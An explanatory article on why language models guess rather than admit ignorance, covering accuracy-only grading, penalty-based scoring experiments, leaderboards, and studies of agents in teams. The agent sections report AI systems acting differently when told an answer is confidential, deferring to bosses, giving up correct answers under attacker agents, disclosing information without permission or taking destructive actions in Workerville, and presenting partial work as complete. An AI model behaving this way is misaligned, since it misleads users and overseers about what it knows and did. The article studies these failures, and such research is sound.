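Even if no rater has ever preferred a confident tone, a model can learn to bluff when a program gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Many tests of language models are graded this way. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, April 2026; preprint September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this grading helps explain why models still make things up, even though researchers know many ways to reduce the problem.

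When asked in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer, and none signaled ignorance. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

### Facts that appear only once

Developers first train a model to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that a model trained this way will make errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their rule of thumb is that the model's error rate on arbitrary facts will be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

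The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from the text.

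No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so the model can't work out the ones missing from its training text. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues treat the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, which is fair because nothing in the training depended on them. A model that imitates its training text will still give a date about as often as the text does, and for people it has never read about, the date will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

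The full result is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else, and *W* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures how far the model's outputs depart from the training text in how often they fall among the answers it considers likely. With *s* at 20%, 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the error rate must be at least 18%. With one million examples the guarantee is only 8%, so the rule of thumb needs a lot of data.

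A model can avoid the bound by departing from its training text, which makes δ large. It could, for example, say "I don't know" about everyone it has never read about. The theorem therefore doesn't make false answers inevitable, but it implies that some step after next-word prediction has to remove them. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text isn't enough, because the model learns roughly how often people make them and still gives a date the rest of the time.

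The bound also doesn't cover facts that appear often. Academic papers tend to be mentioned in many places, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a worse way to store titles than a database.

### Why abstaining never wins

Later training could teach the model to abstain where it would otherwise invent a date, but right-or-wrong grading gives developers a reason not to teach it this. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns 0, so guessing is better whenever *p* is above zero. On 1,000 questions with a 5% chance of guessing right, a model that always guesses earns about 50 points and makes about 950 errors, while a model that always abstains earns nothing. The adviser who cares only about reputation bluffs for much the same reason, since a wrong guess damages the adviser's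 reputation no more than admitting ignorance does.

Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

GPT-5-mini scores lower than o4-mini on accuracy, although o4-mini makes more than three times as many errors. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower only because it declined to guess.

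GPT-5-mini also seems to have declined the questions it was more likely to get wrong. When forced to guess, it answered an additional 62% or so of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so roughly 9% of the extra guesses were right. When it could choose, 43% of its answers were right. A model graded on accuracy gets no credit for telling these two groups of questions apart.

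Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten influential tests that featured on leaderboards in June 2025. Only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, but it gave little. On its 10-point scale, "I don't know" might earn a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors could earn a 5 or 6.

Kalai and colleagues say that developers effectively optimize for leaderboard scores when they choose data, training methods and which models to release. This is the least tested part of the argument. It is very plausible, since developers advertise the scores, but the article doesn't measure how much this optimization changes the models.

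### The confidence threshold

The traditional way to discourage guessing is to penalize errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. Answering with a probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only if *p*(1 + *L*) is greater than *L*. The confidence threshold is therefore

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

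With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving *t* points for an abstention and nothing for an error. If abstaining earns 0.75, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Subtracting *t* from these scores and dividing by 1 − *t* turns them into the penalty version, so both versions rank models the same way.

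No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use, because inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's weight limit. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. The same model could then guess freely in a quiz but withhold uncertain answers when errors would do more harm.

### The experiment with stated penalties

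They tested the proposal on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time, using penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The instructions described the rule as credit for abstaining, not as a penalty. They wanted to know which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing false answers:

1. The model answers the question twice.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers are consistent.
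3. If they are, it gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains.

Each cell in the table gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
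| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check reduced errors for all four models but lowered their accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

At zero, the model was instructed never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with one in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The gains of 0.01 to 0.02 are therefore less impressive than they sound, because they came from choosing well between guesses.

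The table also shows that, at a penalty of 1, the check improved scores even when nobody had told the models about the penalty. The penalty is enough to make abstaining worthwhile, and stating it also lets a model adjust. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18 once it was told the rule.

The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

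### Whether models follow a stated rule

A model that abstains more when given a scoring rule may be following the rule or just reacting to the word "abstain". *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) separated these explanations by varying the threshold and the wording independently. The main tests used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training. In some tests, Moon added a line to the stated rule: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average.

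| Instruction | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and added line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points. Even without a scoring rule, models given the line abstained on 54% of questions. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had no useful effect, and with the rule alone it slightly reduced abstention.

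A higher threshold can't add many abstentions when 93% of replies are already abstentions. But Moon also tested larger and different models, with up to 32 billion parameters, and four of these abstained only 38% to 66% of the time with the added line. Raising the threshold increased their abstention rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

A model that follows the rule, and whose confidence in an answer stays the same, should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Given only the rule, the models did this on an average of 13.5% of questions, and the worst version did it on 40%. Stating a threshold could conceivably change a model's confidence, in which case some of these reversals would not break the rule.

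One explanation is that the models don't know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon gave them the rule and the probability that their own answer was correct, then asked whether they would give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. Two of the four model families gave their own confidence about as much weight as the probability Moon supplied, so the test is less clear for them. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher (0.46 and 0.31), but they still barely responded to the threshold when deciding whether to give their own answers in the main test.

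These are small models, and the four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did at least move in the right direction. Moon also cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues in which large models abstained more as the threshold rose but didn't follow it closely. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Larger models seem to treat a higher threshold as a cue for more caution without applying the number accurately.

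Other studies that Moon cites also found that wording affects abstention. Ling and colleagues found that adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions inflated abstention, and Kim and Jung found that an instruction to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty. In Moon's own tests at a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. An operator who rewrites a prompt may therefore unintentionally change how often the system admits ignorance.

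Asking a model to be honest does not always work. In the OpenAI preprint, an open model was told to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and it still invented dates.

Abstentions can also be hard to recognize. With the rule alone, more than a third of the replies that Moon's grader counted as abstentions had no phrase like "I don't know" in the first sentence. A reader would have to read on to find out that the reply didn't answer the question.

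Alternatively, a separate program can apply the threshold instead of the model. Moon had the models answer every question, then used the true-or-false method of Kadavath and colleagues to get a confidence score for each answer. The scores were converted to probabilities using questions with known answers, and a program then withheld every answer below the threshold. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, it let through 46%, 17% and 4% of answers. This method clearly did better than the added line at the 50% threshold, but the results at 75% were inconclusive.

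An outside threshold controls how often the system answers, but its benefit also depends on whether the probabilities are still accurate for the questions people ask. When Moon calibrated the scores on one set of trivia questions and applied that calibration to another, the program let through 29% of answers at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had abstained on everything.

### Training on correct answers

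Right-or-wrong grading can also shape a model directly when developers use the grade as the reward in reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues' formula for approval feedback applies here too.

Suppose a model abstains on 50% of its attempts at a question, answers correctly on 10% and answers wrongly on 40%. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, optimizing with a strength (β) of 2 changes the shares to about 31% abstentions, 45% correct answers and 24% errors. Abstentions and errors shrink by the same proportion because both get a reward of 0.

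That is harmless for this question, since the model has become more likely to give the right answer. The risk is that the model may also have picked up a general habit of answering, which it would apply to questions that weren't in the training and whose answers it can't have learned there. The formula also implies that lucky guesses create the pressure to answer. If the model's attempts at a question are all wrong, every answer has the same weight and nothing changes.

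The direct evidence is weaker than the argument. AbstentionBench, a 2025 test by Kirichenko and colleagues, is subtitled "Reasoning LLMs fail on unanswerable questions", and developers rely heavily on rewards for correct answers to train reasoning models. Moon also cites a study by Huang and colleagues in which confident errors increased over the training stages of an open model, Tulu 3. But those stages include training on human or simulated preferences, so rewards for correct answers may not be the cause.

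The two OpenAI models suggest that the effect isn't inevitable. Both are reasoning models, but o4-mini almost never abstained on SimpleQA, while GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions. A cleaner test would measure how often one model abstains before and after training on right-or-wrong rewards alone. Li and colleagues ran this kind of training on math problems but measured the model's confidence, not how often it abstained.

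Penalizing errors during training can make models abstain too often. In work by Che and colleagues that Moon cites, models that could abstain sometimes ended up abstaining on everything.

### How current models score

The best current figures come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100. When the test launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

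The current version is described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. A model that gets 90 out of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers are wrong.

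On 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest main score (54) and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (68%). The published figures are enough to estimate the breakdown of each model's replies.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Partly right or no answer | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | about 69% |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
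| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 45 | about 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 would be comfortably ahead under right-or-wrong grading. A penalty of 1 reverses the order, and a penalty of 3 leaves Fable with a score near zero. Fable might abstain more if it were told about the penalty of 3, so the last row shows how it behaved in this test, not the best it could do.

The hallucination rate of Gemini models has fallen from 88% to 11% in a year. The earlier figure is Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the first version of the test, where its accuracy was 54%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the accuracy figures aren't comparable. The hallucination rate should be less affected because it leaves out the questions a model gets right, so the fall probably reflects a real change in how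 often Gemini models guess instead of declining to answer.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. This alone doesn't show that Argon is good at recognizing what it doesn't know, because a model that abstained on every question would have a rate of 0%. The measure doesn't account for over-abstention, where a model declines questions it would have answered correctly.

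Short factual questions also miss some common kinds of false confidence. Staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The first results, published in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, cover 22 questions, some on contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and none of the chatbots repeated the main piece of misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

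In these cases the chatbot needed to answer and add that a figure might have changed, or that the rules differ in Scotland, rather than abstain. Twenty-two questions are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they show that a chatbot can do well at declining to answer obscure trivia questions and still leave out a caveat that affects someone's rights.

### Whether leaderboards have changed

Some scoring has moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. AA-Omniscience penalizes errors, and Artificial Analysis seems to have included it in a version of the composite index it uses to rank models. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite, also uses a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. In a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, a document that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains even one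 material hallucination.

The change is far from complete. Artificial Analysis still lists tests such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which Kalai and colleagues identified as giving no credit for "I don't know". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers AA-Omniscience in its chapter on responsible AI. That gives the test more attention, but headline scores can easily outweigh a separate measure of honesty if most of them still reward guessing.

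Even the new scores use a fairly lenient penalty. Subtracting one point for each error makes guessing worthwhile for any model that is more than 50% sure, a threshold far too low for medical or legal advice. Scores that sort replies into right, wrong and abstained also give no extra credit for hedging, so a model that is 60% sure gets the same score whether it writes "I would guess" or states the answer as fact. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and would like future tests to account for such phrases.

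## How authority, peers and chains of reporting change what an agent admits

Even after training, what a model admits can depend on who it is talking to and who else will see the answer. Many companies now use models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a search engine or a code editor, often alongside other agents. Researchers have begun to test whether these agents defer to bosses and colleagues as people do. Most experiments measure agreement or rule-breaking, so they provide only indirect evidence of whether agents admit ignorance.

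### Talking to a boss

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) cast six language models as bosses and subordinates in 14 pairs of jobs, such as principal and teacher. In some conversations, one agent tried to change the other's view on a topic. In others, one asked for something the other should have refused, such as a dirty joke.

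Bosses persuaded the other agent more often than subordinates did, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points depending on the model. Agents also complied with improper requests more often when the boss asked, by 2.0 to 3.7 points. With GPT-5, the boss succeeded 7.4% of the time and the subordinate 5.2%. These gaps are small, and within each model family they were mostly smaller in the larger versions, so current models may defer even less.

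The researchers also compared versions of two open models before and after preference training, a form of approval feedback, and found no significant difference in how much the models deferred to rank. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini says that agents "are simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation". Two models are too few to rule out a role for approval feedback, but the result suggests that models learn much of this deference from the human text they are trained to predict.

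When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 to show no bias towards authority, the gap between bosses and subordinates nearly closed, because hardly anyone could persuade the model. Bosses' success rate fell from 18.2% to 1.8%, and subordinates' from 15.7% to 1.6%. An agent this hard to persuade will rarely defer to a boss, even when the boss is right.

### On and off the record

Training can make a model sycophantic toward everyone. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agreement also depends on the audience. Two agents discussed whether to promote someone, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. At each turn, an agent gave one answer that the other would see and one that the prompt described as confidential. In some runs, the prompt also gave one agent a reason to please the other, such as a debt to a sponsor.

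That agent's public and confidential decisions differed 2.8% of the time without such a reason and 39.9% of the time with one. The figure fell to 0.5% when extra background supported the agent's own position, so a longer or more dramatic prompt alone doesn't explain the effect. The ten models ranged from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In the promotion scenario, one agent said off the record that it had "aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", and that the evidence for promotion was still insufficient. This comes close to hiding ignorance, because the committee heard a recommendation without being told that the case for it was incomplete.

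Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the confidential answers as the models' real beliefs. That seems right, since a model playing a junior colleague may write a frank aside because such scenes usually contain one. But the reason matters little to someone relying on the public answer, because the same model with the same information would often have recommended something else if the prompt had promised confidentiality.

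### Going along with peers

According to spiral of silence theory, people who hold a minority view keep quiet for fear of isolation. The majority then looks larger than it is, and more people fall silent. This explanation doesn't carry over directly to language models, so Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Spiral of Silence in Large Language Model Agents* whether text prediction alone could produce the same pattern. They proposed testing agents with and without a history of earlier opinions, and with and without a persona.

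Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when such silence does lasting damage. Their model uses three rates:

- *c* is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often an agent that goes along also adopts that answer privately.
- *γ* is how often hearing dissent moves agents from a wrong answer to the right one, minus how often it does the reverse.

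Suppose nearly everyone in a group starts out wrong. The few who are right gain ground when they speak up, and lose ground when they go along and come to adopt the wrong answer. Their share grows only if

(1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*

which means that *c* must be below a critical rate:

*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*)

If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, the critical rate of withholding dissent is about 55%. At 40%, the left side of the inequality is 0.36 and the right side is 0.20, so the correct minority grows. At 70%, the two sides are 0.18 and 0.35, and the minority dies out.

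Mansuri and colleagues then measured these rates in teams of real models, where each agent held only part of the evidence. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. An instruction can therefore change how much a trained model discloses, at least when it is disclosing a disagreement. On three of four sets of tasks, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above the critical rate.

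Forcing every agent to state its private answer doesn't always help. When the researchers tried this with four models, only one improved noticeably, because the other three had hardly been withholding anything. Models that reason at length before answering withheld less than others, but they adopted the majority's answer more readily. They also tended to share the evidence that supported their own answer and keep back the evidence that pointed to the right one.

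An agent that gives in may still carry a trace of its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for this in the activations of four models. In three of them, agents that had yielded to the majority reportedly still represented the intermediate fact behind their first answer, alongside the one behind their peers' answer. The paper calls this a represented premise, not a belief.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found nearly the opposite problem. They had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds and instructed up to three of them, the attackers, to argue for a false answer. After each round, they asked the other agents for a private answer. Without an attacker, 0.6% of these agents ended up with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

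With three attackers, agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. The agents that still had the right answer defended it poorly, rejecting the false claim in 61.9% of their turns and ignoring it or hedging in most of the others.

In this setting, a hedge is almost useless as a signal because it can come from an agent that knows the answer and is being polite, or from one that has already accepted the falsehood. Huang and colleagues found that 21.2% of the privately wrong turns were hedges and another 36.6% ignored the claim, so someone reading the discussion would have greatly underestimated how often agents had accepted the falsehood.

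The results probably differ because the studies applied different kinds of pressure. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues gave an agent a social reason to agree on a matter of judgment, which changed its public answer more than its confidential one. Huang and colleagues had attackers repeat a false claim, which changed the private answers too. Asking an agent in confidence may reveal a doubt that social pressure kept out of its public answer, but it can't recover a correct answer that the agent has already given up.

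### Two broad tests of agents at work

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao et al., October 2026) applied research on harmful behavior by employees to AI agents. The researchers gave six models 210 workplace tasks under 16 conditions, which varied how the supervisor treated the agent, what other agents encouraged and what the agent's stored memories contained. They recorded whether the agent disclosed information without permission, did something destructive or delivered deficient work.

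Replacing a supportive supervisor with an adverse one raised the share of runs with at least one of these outcomes by 42.7 percentage points. The increase was 39.8 points for peers and 33.5 for memories. The effects were not additive. Unauthorized disclosure rose from 16.5% with no adverse influence to 60.1% with two, then fell to 50.3% with all three.

Luo and colleagues compare the effect of adverse supervisors in Workerville to that of abusive bosses on human staff, who may break rules out of resentment. But the adverse supervisor also pressed for immediate action before approval, or asked for restricted material or a risky operation, so some of the increase may be ordinary obedience, which weakens the comparison.

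Supportive conditions didn't always help. When an agent had hostile memories, adding both a supportive supervisor and protective peers raised the rate of harmful outcomes by 14.5 points. If those conditions work like psychological safety in a human team, they should have lowered it. Luo and colleagues don't know why the rate rose, and they warn against assuming that agents and people behave alike for the same reasons.

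Workerville doesn't measure whether an agent admits that it doesn't know something. The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, from November 2026, comes a little closer to measuring this. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork. In each task, a scripted teammate causes a problem. The researchers scored a model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts, so a failure should reflect its teamwork and not a lack of ability.

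Two aspects are most relevant here. In one, a teammate has the decisive fact but doesn't realize it matters, and the model has to ask for it. In the other, the model takes over from a weaker model that has cheated or left a false record, and has to check the work, repair it and tell the team. The table compares scores on these two aspects with scores for reporting a teammate's misconduct.

| Model | Getting a missing fact | Taking over bad work | Reporting misconduct |
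|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92% | 64% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74% | 70% | 100% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 52% | 81% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 | 24% | 86% | 100% |

All six models almost always reported misconduct, including Grok 4.7, which usually failed to get the missing fact. A model that reports a colleague's misconduct may therefore still fail to request information it lacks.

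Even the scores for getting a missing fact don't directly measure willingness to admit ignorance, because a model may fail by not noticing that anything is missing, or may ask a good question without saying it is unsure. These results come from each model's lightest reasoning setting, but high reasoning effort added at most 5.7 points to a model's overall score.

### Saying "I don't know" out of character

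The way a model describes itself can affect how often it admits ignorance, even when its knowledge stays the same. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) trained open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. One version of each model learned reactions written from the belief of being incapable, and another learned reactions to the same events written from the belief of being capable. Neither set contained factual questions.

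The researchers then gave both versions 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with "I don't know" as an extra option. The first two columns of figures show the average probability of that option on questions that both versions answered correctly when it wasn't offered. The last column shows the difference between the versions across the whole test.

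| Model | "Incapable" version | "Capable" version | Difference across all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 3.1% | 6.8 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 15.8 points |

Across five pairs of trained models, the "incapable" version assigned "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" version did. This was over-abstention rather than greater honesty, because the two versions got almost the same number of questions right when "I don't know" was not an option.

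The extra abstentions were also about as common on questions the models got right as across the whole test, whereas an honest model would add them mainly where its answers were wrong. For Llama, the gap between the versions was 6.7 points on questions that both versions got right and 6.8 points across the whole test. For Qwen, the gap was slightly larger on the questions that both got right. Some of the right answers were surely lucky guesses, for which "I don't know" would have been fair, but luck can't explain why the extra abstentions weren't more common on questions with wrong answers.

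For the person relying on the model, these admissions are much like random warnings, which don't show which answers to check. The experiment is limited because it compares two opposite beliefs only with each other and measures the probability of an option, not what a model writes in conversation. But just describing the belief in the prompt also produced the effect in three of four models. A company that gives its assistant a humble personality could therefore make it admit ignorance more often without making those admissions more informative.

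### How organizations lose doubt

A doubt can also disappear after someone has admitted it. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption. It happens when people draw conclusions from evidence and pass on the conclusions without the evidence. The next person can't easily judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion, so they have to trust whoever drew it. This can happen even when nobody is afraid or dishonest. Some absorption is unavoidable because a manager can't read everything their staff have read.

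The space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck its left wing during its January launch. Engineers had estimated the damage with a program based on tests with much smaller pieces. One of their slides had a reassuring title about the test data, but its last lines noted that the foam was far outside the range of the tests, at 1,920 cubic inches compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests.

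The engineers presented their analysis to a manager, who summarized it for the mission's leaders. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003), the leaders heard that there was no threat to the flight's safety, but they did not hear how uncertain the analysis was. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

Uncertainty absorption was only part of the problem. Managers had also turned down requests for images of the wing, and the board criticized a culture in which engineers found it hard to press their concerns. Still, the slide shows how a decision can fail to reflect a doubt that was in the analysis.

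### How agents lose doubt

Uncertainty may be especially likely to get lost when agents pass work to each other. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that one agent usually hands the next a finished product, such as a search query or a completed form. Suppose an agent has to choose between two customers with similar names and is only 51% sure of its choice. The form it fills in looks exactly like one from an agent that was 99% sure. The next agent may notice a problem later, but it can't tell from the form that the first agent was unsure.

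Hedges in ordinary prose also tend to get lost when information is passed along. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) followed information through a chain of 100 AI transmissions. The people, places and organizations tended to remain, while hedges and quotations disappeared early. A budget described as "likely to increase" could become one that would increase. Asking the model at the end of the chain to write for a human reader restored almost nothing, because the details were already gone.

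People drop hedges in much the same way. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), which examines how language models change the certainty of text they rewrite, cites studies showing that press releases, news stories and social media don't faithfully preserve scientists' expressions of doubt.

How often agents drop the warning that a claim is unverified depends on the task. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tracked claims that someone had authorized an action, each with a note that nobody had verified the authorization. Summarizers dropped the unverified status completely in 10% to 13% of outputs. Models that compressed information into memory notes dropped it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model. In one example, the output was an instruction to reset the CEO's password and send the new one "as per authorization".

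Even if each summary drops a warning only 12% of the time, the warning has about a 53% chance of surviving five successive summaries (0.88⁵), assuming the losses are independent.

*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) measured how the wording of a stored claim affects the agent that reads it. Agents granted requests 85% of the time when the claim was stated plainly and less than 25% of the time when it carried a real hedge, so losing the hedge can change what an agent does. Markers of hearsay, such as "reportedly", fell in between at 43% to 57%, but their effect was erratic. With "I heard", one model never granted the request and another granted it 85% of the time.

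The paper therefore recommends storing the claim itself in tentative words instead of attaching a label. The model that writes the memory kept more of the user's hedges when told to, but it still dropped some. One model granted requests whatever the wording, so keeping every hedge would not have helped in its case.

### Claiming to be finished, and stopping to ask

An agent can also mislead by presenting partial work as complete. Suppose a manager asks for every open complaint against a supplier, but the agent has permission to read only two of the three folders containing them. If the search tool silently leaves out the third folder, the agent may produce an accurate list of what it found and call it complete. It has no doubt to report because it doesn't know that a folder is missing.

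*Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests whether systems disclose that restricted evidence is missing from their answers. Simple reference systems that silently filtered out the restricted evidence did extremely badly in all three groups of tasks, while those that explicitly reported the gap never made an unsafe claim of completeness. Early runs with real language models were more mixed, with some models claiming too much and others too little, depending on the scenario. The contrast between the reference systems still suggests that better tools are part of the remedy, because an agent can tell the user that results were hidden if its search tool reports it.

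When a person has the missing information, the agent has to decide whether to stop and ask. Suppose a coding agent is 80% sure which of two features a user wants it to change. A wrong guess would waste an hour of the user's time, while a question would take five minutes. Guessing would waste 12 minutes on average (0.2 × 60), so the agent should ask. It should guess only if it is at least about 92% sure.

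Common tests give developers little reason to train agents to make this judgment well. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes, most capability benchmarks score whether an agent succeeds, not whether it signals that it is likely to fail. If a test has nobody to answer questions, an agent that stops to ask fails, while one that guesses might pass. Right-or-wrong grading of single questions encourages guessing in the same way, but an agent may build hours of further work on a wrong guess.

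## How people respond when a system says it is unsure

A signal of ignorance is useful only if the person relying on the system then does something different, such as checking the answer or asking someone else. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish trust, an attitude towards an adviser, from reliance, a decision to act on the advice. Someone can trust an adviser less for admitting doubt and still follow the advice. Reliance determines whether a wrong answer does harm, but attitudes also matter because developers train models on people's ratings.

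### Confident advisers and their mistakes

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. The students tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to a reasonably well calibrated one. They also thought that the overconfident adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, had been right more often. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic. In Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), Stone said that people draw these conclusions "even when that is not the case".

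Overconfidence is hard to spot when people don't compare an adviser's stated confidence with the results. Suppose two advisers each predict the direction of 20 stocks, and both get 14 right. One said "70%" every time and was perfectly calibrated. The other said "95%" every time and should have got 19 right. Without that comparison, the two seem equally accurate, and the second just sounds surer.

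Research on witnesses, however, seems to show that hesitancy can protect credibility. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes studies by Tenney and colleagues in which people read hypothetical eyewitness testimony. An error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less harm to a hesitant one's. Sah and colleagues also cite a 2012 study by Anderson and colleagues as evidence that confident people gain status more easily, so people can benefit from overconfidence as long as nobody notices their errors.

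Sah and colleagues suspected that the results differed because some people could discover errors more easily than others. In their second experiment, 377 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from five head-and-shoulders photographs. After each guess, they saw an adviser's estimate and could revise their own. They believed the adviser had seen a full-body picture. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure, and unsure ones about 30%. In each group, some advisers were always right and others were always wrong.

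Some participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, others could buy this information with a lottery ticket, and the rest never found out. The table shows how far people moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's, where 100% means adopting it completely.

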